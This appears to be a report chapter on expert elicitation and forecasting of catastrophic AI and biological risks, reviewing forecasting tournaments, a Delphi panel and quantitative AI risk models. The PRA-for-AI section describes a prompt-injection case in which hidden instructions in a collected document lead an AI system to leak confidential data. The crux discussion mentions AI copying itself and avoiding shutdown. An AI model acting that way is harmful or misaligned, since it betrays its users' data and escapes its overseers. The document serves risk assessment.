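The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of estimates. Experts first research the question and answer it alone. For the probability of an event, they give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, in that order, to avoid anchoring. The group then sees all the answers and discusses the differences, online or in person, with a facilitator. Each expert makes a second, anonymous estimate, and analysts combine these mathematically, for which they can use Cooke's weights. The experts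 don't have to agree, so people who use the result can see how much disagreement remains.

Recent evidence strengthens the case for preserving disagreement among experts. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts and found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to have better calibration scores on panels whose members were generally well calibrated, but dissenters did better on poorly calibrated panels. An official who doesn't already know how well calibrated a panel is therefore can't treat its consensus as a sign that its judgements are accurate.

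### Calibration training and forecasting tournaments

Experts can also practise through calibration training, in which they answer a set of questions with ranges they are 90% sure contain the true values, learn how many did, and try again. In a common exercise, they choose between winning a prize if the truth lies in their range and winning it if a spinner with a 90% chance of success comes up. Those who prefer the spinner are less than 90% sure of their range and should widen it. Rae and Alexander report that practice with feedback reduces both systematic errors and overconfidence. But most of the research used questions that already had answers, so its relevance to forecasts is partly assumed. Training also doesn't increase people's knowledge of the subject.

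Forecasting tournaments test judgement on real future events. In 2011, the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started one in which five university teams competed over four years. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts on hundreds of political, economic and military questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project won. Its experiments found that a short course in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams both improved accuracy. Grouping the best forecasters together, about 2% of participants known as "superforecasters", also improved accuracy.

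It is less clear why superforecasters did well. Rae and Alexander list the project's own suggestions, which include intelligence, willingness to change one's mind, practice, motivation and discussion with other good forecasters. They point out that superforecasters may also have known more about current affairs. If so, their advantage might not extend to laboratory accidents or new technologies.

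The team that developed IDEA also took part, using groups of about ten people. From the third year, it put the previous year's best performers into a group of their own without telling them, to test whether past performance predicts future performance. This is a better test than cross-validation because it compares scores on earlier events with forecasts of later ones. The test is limited, though, because most of the questions resolved within a year.

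Averaging forecasts works because errors in opposite directions cancel, but adding more forecasters can't remove an error that they all share. If the truth is 25 and two people guess 10 and 30, their errors average 10, but their average guess of 20 is wrong by only 5. If they guess 10 and 20, both guesses are too low and their average is wrong by 10, the same as the expected error from picking one guess at random.

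Averaged probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%, and researchers on the winning team found that moving them towards 0% or 100% improved accuracy. One formula replaces p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 70% into 84%. It also turns a 1% chance of catastrophe into about 1 in 10,000. Results from political questions, which are resolved often, may justify the change from 70% to 84%, but they provide very little evidence for reducing the chance of catastrophe a hundredfold.

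### Test questions for an event without precedent

Every method of scoring experts assumes that the test questions resemble the real question. In an early experiment by Cooke and two colleagues, experienced specialists did much better than inexperienced ones on questions from their own field, but the two groups did about equally well on general-knowledge questions. Good calibration in one subject is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in another, which is why the classical model requires test questions from the experts' field.

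For a catastrophe that has never happened, it isn't obvious which field the experts' test questions should come from. The probability that an engineered virus starts a pandemic depends on virology, laboratory practice, criminal motives and the response of governments. An expert might answer ten questions about virus growth perfectly and know nothing about criminal motives. For AI, the technology may also change greatly between the test and the event.

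The classical model also tests experts on larger probabilities than those of many catastrophic risks. It tests whether they can identify the highest and lowest 5% of possibilities, but not whether they can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that events an expert rates at 1 in 1,000 happen no more often than that would take about 3,000 such questions with none of the events happening, which is far more questions than any panel has answered.

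Cross-validation uses performance on some test questions to predict performance on others, so it can show only that performance carries over within the set. Adding more of these studies can't settle whether it also carries over to a question outside the set. Rae and Alexander conclude that only past performance can identify people who are good at forecasting risks, and that for rare disasters there isn't enough of it.

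Defenders of scoring can reasonably ask what an official should do instead. Suppose one expert's 90% ranges contained the true answer about 90% of the time on questions from the field, and another's did so only half the time. Few people would ignore the difference. I think the defenders are right to count poor scores against an expert, because bad results on easier questions are a good reason to doubt someone on a harder one.

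 Good results are a much weaker reason for trust.

Analysts can narrow the gap by testing experts on parts of the problem. Before an uplift trial, for example, experts could predict how many novices will succeed with and without an AI model. Analysts could then give more weight to the most accurate experts when estimating that step. They should not apply the same weights to untested steps, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

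### Judgement as a check on formal methods

*Risk Assessment as a Subjective Process* (Strauch, 1980), a RAND Corporation paper, argues that judgement must correct formal procedures as well as be corrected by them. An analyst has to turn an untidy problem into a model, calculate a result and decide what the result means for the original problem. Formal rules govern only the calculation. Strauch compares formal procedures to central vision, which is sharp but narrow, and judgement to peripheral vision, which is blurred but can detect a danger at the edge.

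Strauch gave two examples of dangers that assessors missed because they shared a mistaken assumption, which more careful arithmetic would not have corrected. American intelligence agencies expected the Shah of Iran to stay in power because they agreed that religion was not a major force in political change. The risk assessment for the USS Pueblo, which North Korea seized in 1968, relied heavily on a consensus that nobody would attack a vessel in international waters.

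But both assumptions were also judgements, and experienced people shared them, so the examples are better evidence for inviting dissent than for trusting intuition. Strauch wrote that good judgement takes experience, intelligence and hard thought, so he was not defending snap opinions. However, experts on unprecedented catastrophes gain experience without the feedback that would show whose judgement is good.

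Expert judgement is still useful for challenging a calculated estimate, as the reviewers of the Kansas laboratory did. But when experts don't give an estimate of their own, their doubts are harder to score for accuracy than the calculation they challenge.

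## How expert forecasts about AI have compared with events

Most published figures for the risk of an AI catastrophe are probabilities people gave when asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, is a common source. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 against events. But some people who made such estimates also predicted nearer events, and the outcomes of many of those predictions are now known.

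### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and finally revised their forecasts in mixed teams. They also wrote down their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

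The institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. It's unclear whether any event in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this definition. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death killed about a fifth of humanity but took decades. Hadshar, in an analysis written with the institute, gives the median estimates for AI:

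| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of debate hardly narrowed this gap, although participants could earn money by persuading others. They think this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayes' theorem requires. It is less puzzling if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody can prove them wrong for decades.

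Nobody can check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward the forecasters, so for questions beyond 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. The participants who did this best gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had probably talked to before. Reciprocal scoring rewards knowing what a group thinks, but Cooke's study of 40 expert panels found that agreement within a panel did not predict its accuracy.

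The format in which people give their answers can also change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public about extinction, and those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An employee said in the discussion below the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that this had surprised the staff, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand. Ezra Karger, who led the research, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

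The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members consider AI a grave danger. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The 3% is therefore the median forecast of 29 people who were willing to spend months on the subject, and AI experts in general may think differently.

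### Scoring the short-term questions

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025.

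| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. These odds overstate how badly the participants did, because faster general progress in language models lay behind all four results, which makes their errors closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

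Forecasters made the same error in an earlier experiment. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, and the real scores were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The researchers had apparently corrected their error after seeing the results, as the third criterion requires.

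Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change in general, which made them less accurate than experts about AI and more accurate about hydrogen. Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

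The institute also checked whether the more accurate participants had different views on extinction. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, for AI and for the other threats.

This result doesn't show that people who worry about AI and people who don't are equally likely to be right about 2100. Karger and colleagues found that those who were very worried made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. If both camps expected much the same of 2024, then events in 2024 could not favour either. More questions resolve in 2030, and some may separate the camps better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

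### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* includes a forecast that was out of date before publication. For the study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that an AI model did as well as the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

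Most participants thought no model would reach this level until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A second survey, which the institute began after August 2025, gives reason to doubt that the experts' estimate is now 1.5%. The median of its 77 respondents was again 0.3% for 2028, although the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage without killing 100,000 people. The comparison is rough because the two panels were different and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Still, people may be poor at predicting how an event would change their beliefs.

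The second survey accompanied an uplift trial by Active Site, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI in biology. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models, including some without their usual biological safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with the forecasts:

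| | Completed all three tasks with internet only | Completed all three tasks with AI models too |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated AI, and the virologists, who knew most about the laboratory work, overestimated it most. Only four or five novices in each group succeeded, so the true success rate with AI could have been as high as about 13%, which is still less than half of what the median respondent expected.

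After learning the result, 26 respondents lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested only one step on the way to an epidemic, so a modest change was reasonable. Respondents had disagreed far more about the whole risk, which a quarter of them put at 0.005% or below and another quarter at 1% or above. Those who best predicted the trial's result had a slightly lower initial median, 0.18%.

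### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

Forecasters also revise their dates for advanced AI as the technology develops. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has done so repeatedly.

A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that a forecaster has been too slow to respond to evidence, though a single revision does not. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. For example, someone who gives an event a 50% chance today and fully expects to say 80% next year should say 80% now. Revisions do not prove that the earlier forecasts were wrong, because the new dates may be wrong too.

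To see what such errors imply for estimates of harm, let A mean that AGI arrives by a certain date. Then

P(catastrophe) = P(A) × P(catastrophe | A) + P(not A) × P(catastrophe | not A)

A forecaster who underestimates AI progress sets P(A) too low. That error is not direct evidence about P(catastrophe | A), which depends on what people do with the technology, whether its goals match theirs, and how well they defend themselves.

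The tournament's closing survey gives a rough estimate of how much P(A) matters. The superforecasters who answered it had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the experts who answered it had given 2%. When they were asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. Superforecasters who became certain of AGI by 2070 would therefore raise their estimate about fourfold and still be well below the experts. They could have been badly wrong about timing, since *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that they gave only a 3.8% chance to "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning AI that makes the world economy more than 15% larger in a year than it had ever been. The experts gave it 16%.

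A follow-up study shows even more clearly that the dispute is mostly about harm. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by then rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every respect, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

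They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. For example, suppose a worried participant gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. The estimate would fall to 6.2% if the development occurred and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, which average to 25% when weighted by their probabilities. One of the best real cruxes was whether the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

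The record of underestimation supports some changes. Estimates for the next few years need more correction than estimates for 2100, because an earlier arrival matters most when the deadline is near. Faster progress also leaves less time to build safeguards, which could raise P(catastrophe | A), although the closing survey covered only AGI by 2070, not AGI by 2027. But estimates of harm should not be multiplied by the factor by which forecasters missed a mathematics benchmark. In the laboratory trial, this would have made forecasts worse.

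### A Delphi panel on 24 risks

The largest recent exercise of this kind is a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, the experts rated whichever of 24 AI risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

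The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably large damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they take cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for some risks.

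| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a probability of at least 10%. With mitigations, all 24 still had a probability of at least 5%.

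These figures are far higher than those from the tournament, where even experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%. Much of the difference comes from the definitions. The tournament's catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, while financial losses alone could qualify in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot, because some AI-related harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. If losses accumulate over the five years, such a harm would get at least halfway to the new threshold without growing. The scale also had no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, so experts who expected a $50 billion loss had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic".

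The study also reports means, while the tournament reported medians. If nine experts say 1% and one says 90%, the median is 1% but the mean is 9.9%. Saeri and colleagues note that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, where a few high answers affect the mean most.

Combining the 24 figures would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI model that helped somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring it.

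The study is open about disagreement, and its data are public. It is weaker on correcting error. It had no test questions, so nobody knows how well calibrated the panel was. People could nominate themselves for the panel, and those who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. Events by September 2030 will partly test the forecasts, although people may dispute whether AI caused a loss, or whether democracy suffered damage equivalent to a million deaths.

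Saeri and colleagues say the averages describe beliefs "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line. Yet they argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable under many frameworks for managing risk and would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. That conclusion depends on the probabilities being roughly right, and they offer little evidence that they are. They found that the estimates agreed with forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten, and a regulator might decide differently if the true risk were 1% rather than 10%. The ranking of the risks may be more useful, but the averages for the top two differ by less than the uncertainty in either.

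### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of extinction risk from AI. They say a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to those who disagree, and that nobody can justify these estimates. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events.

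An estimate can come from past cases, as when an insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers. Some critics argue that there is no suitable group of past cases, or reference class, for extinction caused by AI. People have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths, but none of these shows whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. An estimate can also come from a theory. Astronomers can work out how often giant asteroids hit the Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links them to large ones. There is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and in one forecasting tournament the middle half of AI experts gave probabilities from 0.25% to 12% for extinction by 2100.

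We might trust a guess if the person making it had a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at judging tiny probabilities is unmeasurable in practice. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Let ε be G's minimum, here 0.01. The two differ on only a fraction ε of the questions, and there F's expected advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule is about ε. Over all the questions, F's average advantage is therefore about ε². Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions N, so F's advantage becomes visible when

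1/√N ≈ ε², or N ≈ 1/ε⁴

which is about a hundred million questions. With the Brier score, another common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion.

The calculation is right for those assumptions, but it makes the problem look worse than it is. Almost all of the hundred million questions are about events on which F and G agree. An evaluator could instead ask only about very unlikely events. If G gave 1% to each of 300 independent events with true probabilities near one in a million, G's forecasts would imply about three occurrences, and almost certainly none would happen. By the rule of three, that is enough to reject 1%. Evaluators can therefore detect overestimates of rare events if they collect the right questions. The harder problem is that AI lacks a reference class, so a good record on 300 other rare events may not show that a forecaster is accurate about AI.

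Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change everything are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention possible reasons for underestimation too, but set these aside because they place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. They wrote that if anyone's estimates deserve trust, it is those of superforecasters, whom past research found more accurate than experts. The tournament's later scoring doesn't support this for AI, where superforecasters gave the actual results less than half the probability that experts did.

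A reader of the essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but this is also a judgement about an unprecedented danger, with no reference class or theory behind it. They advise governments to choose policies that are beneficial even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies should not also have to be beneficial if the risk is high. This objection seems fair, because the size of the risk does not depend on who has the burden of proof.

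Another reader observed that the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what people do about it, so an estimate means little unless the forecaster says which precautions it assumes. In the Delphi study, for example, the experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% when they assumed moderate precautions.

### Asking which side of a threshold the risk is on

A government that rejects the estimates still has to decide what to do, but it may not need an exact figure. It can work out the probability at which its decision would change, then check whether all the plausible estimates fall on the same side of that threshold. If they do, arguing about the exact number won't change the decision.

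Suppose a measure costs C, removes a fraction r of the risk, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. Someone who cares only about average costs should adopt it if the probability is above

p* = C / (r × L)

Suppose an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a safeguard would halve the yearly risk of it. At a cost of $100 million a year, the safeguard is worth buying if the yearly risk without it is above 0.02%. The institute's surveys produced medians of 0.2%, 0.3% and 1.5%, and any of these would justify it. At $5 billion a year, the threshold is 1%, and only the 1.5% median would justify it.

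This approach requires less of forecasters, but it still needs a believable range. In the second survey, at least a quarter of respondents initially gave a probability of 0.005% or less, below even the lower threshold. Anyone defending the safeguard would have to explain why those respondents' views don't count, or why the safeguard is worth having anyway. The approach also needs the loss to be finite. Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any cost. In the formula, as L grows without limit, p* falls to zero, and every precaution that reduces the risk at all is required.

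The two camps in the AI debate may already agree on cheap measures. One sceptic in the 2023 discussions said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response as a 25% chance. When asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on reducing existential risks, both superforecasters and experts in the tournament gave AI the largest share. Halting AI development would cost vastly more, and the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it could easily lie between the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%. The decision would then depend on which estimate is right, and eight weeks of discussion barely changed the estimates.

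## Quantitative models of AI risk, judged by the criteria

A risk model traces the path from an AI system's abilities to harm and puts a number on each step. Readers can then see how each step contributes to the overall estimate, which they can't do when experts give only a single probability of catastrophe. Three research groups published leading proposals for such models in 2025 and January 2026, all using techniques from older fields of risk assessment.

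### A guided search for hazards

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) criticise current tests for concentrating on a few familiar dangers. They add that failing to draw out a dangerous ability does not show that the AI model lacks it. Their framework, PRA for AI, favours breadth over precision, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

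Assessors start with a description of the AI system and any available evidence, such as test scores or the results of attempts to bypass its safeguards. They then work through a taxonomy of about 60 "aspects" in four categories: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its affordances (such as access to tools or the internet) and the areas of life it could damage. For each aspect, they imagine the highest level plausible for that system, hold everything else fixed, and ask what new harms become possible. Harm can come from an AI doing something dangerous well, doing something useful badly, or both, as when a skilful planner misunderstands its safety rules.

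Next, assessors trace how each hazard could lead to harm. In one example, somebody plants hidden instructions in an outside document that a company's AI system collects. The system later follows the instructions and sends confidential data to a stranger. Assessors can work forwards from the system's ability to collect documents, as in an event tree, or backwards from the leaked data, as in a fault tree. Doing both gives them a second chance to notice a route they missed.

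They then estimate the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. In the simplest case,

P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse | ability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

If the three probabilities are 50%, 10% and 4%, their product is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Because these figures are rough, assessors put the result into one of nine likelihood bands, most a factor of ten wide. They also put the harm into one of six severity bands. The lowest starts at one death and the highest at 500 million. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. For example, a 1 in 500 chance of 1,000 deaths is level 5.

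This table is a risk matrix, but it is better than most because it gives even a 1 in 50 million chance of a billion deaths a level of 6. However, the top of the scale is too coarse for the main dispute about AI, because the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's estimate of 20% from the 2023 discussions would be only one level apart, at 8 and 9.

The way assessors combine estimates also has drawbacks. When they still disagree after comparing their reasons, the highest estimate stands, to avoid understating the risk. This makes larger teams more likely to overstate it. If each assessor independently has a 20% chance of rating a scenario one level too high, the final rating is too high 20% of the time with one assessor and 67% of the time with five. The summary also shows only the highest level in each group of aspects, so fifty scenarios at level 5 look the same there as one,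 although a separate table counts them.

The best feature of the framework is its log, where assessors record the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind every estimate, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. A reviewer can then challenge one premise without disputing the whole assessment. But the work is slow. The framework's sixty aspects form almost 1,800 pairs, and assessors who want to examine interactions thoroughly must consider which pairs could be dangerous in combination. Wisakanto and colleagues offer shallower versions for organisations with less time.

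### How the framework's authors rate other methods

Wisakanto and colleagues also compared nine ways of assessing AI, including their own, on nine criteria. The table gives some of their ratings. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a scaling policy is a developer's commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable.

| Method | Good proxy for safety | Coverage of threats | Allows for failed safeguards | Objectivity | Considers severity |
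|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benchmarks with private questions | Low | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Evaluations of dangerous abilities | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Scaling policies | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Safety cases | High | Medium | Low | Low | High |
| In-depth audits | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | High | High | High | Low | High |

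Probabilistic risk assessment scores High on seven of the nine criteria, while no other method scores High on more than three. The framework's developers assigned these ratings themselves. According to the project's web page, *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, the ratings rest on "expert analysis", the kind of evidence that most needs checking.

The choice of criteria also favors their method. One criterion is whether a method guides assessors through the range of possible threats, which is what their taxonomy was built to do. None of the criteria covers cost, agreement between teams, or whether a method's results have matched events. According to the web page, the framework is expensive and different assessors may reach inconsistent results, but neither weakness lowers its score. When the paper appeared, the tool for applying the framework was a spreadsheet in initial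 user testing, and full case studies were still to come. The ratings are therefore best read as a description of what each method is designed to do.

The criticisms of the other methods are more convincing than the scores. A benchmark can be objective without measuring how much damage an ability would cause. A safety case can fail because one claim in its chain of argument is false. These weaknesses are good reasons to combine methods, as Wisakanto and colleagues themselves recommend.

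### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

A group led by the organisation SaferAI examines fewer dangers in much more detail. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
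3. Estimate these quantities for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. This is the baseline.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if an AI model reached a given score.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

For deliberate misuse, the main formula is

yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

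Because the four factors are multiplied together, small increases in each can produce a large increase in damage. Suppose 100 groups each attack 20 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. The yearly damage is $20 million. If AI increases each factor by half, the damage rises to about $101 million, five times as much. Estimating the factors separately also shows whether AI makes attacks more numerous or more effective, which call for different defences.

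The baseline comes from police and company records, news reports and case studies, and specialists then review it. To test whether such a review would catch mistakes, the group sent one expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. One reviewer is a small sample, but few assessments include any such test, and it would be easy to repeat.

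In the fifth step, experts consider benchmark tasks in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimate what the chance of success or the number of attackers would be if that were the hardest task an AI model could reliably solve. Connecting these estimates gives a curve from benchmark score to risk. When a developer releases a new model, analysts can use its score to update the risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

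### Nine cyber scenarios

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, with attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and measures all harm in dollars. The researchers considered about two dozen benchmarks and kept two, one made up of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and the other of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

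The study compared two levels of AI with the baseline. The first was the best performance available in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of the puzzles and 12.5% of the vulnerability tasks. The second was a hypothetical AI model that could solve all of both. The 2025 level raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and the higher level raised the estimates significantly further. AI did not consistently favour skilled or unskilled attackers, and no single factor explained most of the increase.

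The researchers call these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The 2025 level is also more than a year old. The curves work for newer models until those models solve the hardest tasks. After that, the estimated risk stops rising even if AI becomes more capable.

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, which concerned extortion of small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The study followed the IDEA procedure, with two rounds of estimates. In each round, every expert had to give 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI, with a range and a reason for each estimate. The process took weeks or months.

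The specialists agreed fairly well on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers, especially for more capable AI. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were unusual, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This doesn't measure accuracy, and the study had no questions with known answers, so it can't show which experts deserved more weight. The simulation gave all nine equal weight.

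### Language models as experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than busy specialists will provide. Murray and colleagues therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. For each estimate, they gave the model the baseline, a description of a benchmark task and a profile of the expert to imitate. They instructed it to work out what solving the task would require, propose a range, look for overconfidence and then give a final answer. One human expert checked all the results for implausible values.

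In the scenario that people also estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors in the damage formula are quantities, so moderate differences compound. If each of the three is 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large. The human estimates of how much AI increased total risk were sometimes more than ten times as high as the model's.

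The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the real ones did, but this may be only because one language model produced all five experts' estimates. For some factors, the language model also gave lower figures for harder tasks. This was a more obvious mistake, because the instructions specified that an AI model able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too, so a harder task should never imply a lower risk.

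Murray and colleagues report several other checks of the language model. It distinguished hard tasks from easy ones, and its estimates changed sensibly when the attackers or defenders in a scenario became stronger. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the two groups of human experts. Its estimates for the same AI models differed by at most 3.6 percentage points when based on two benchmarks that measured similar abilities. These checks show that its answers are fairly consistent, but not that they are right.

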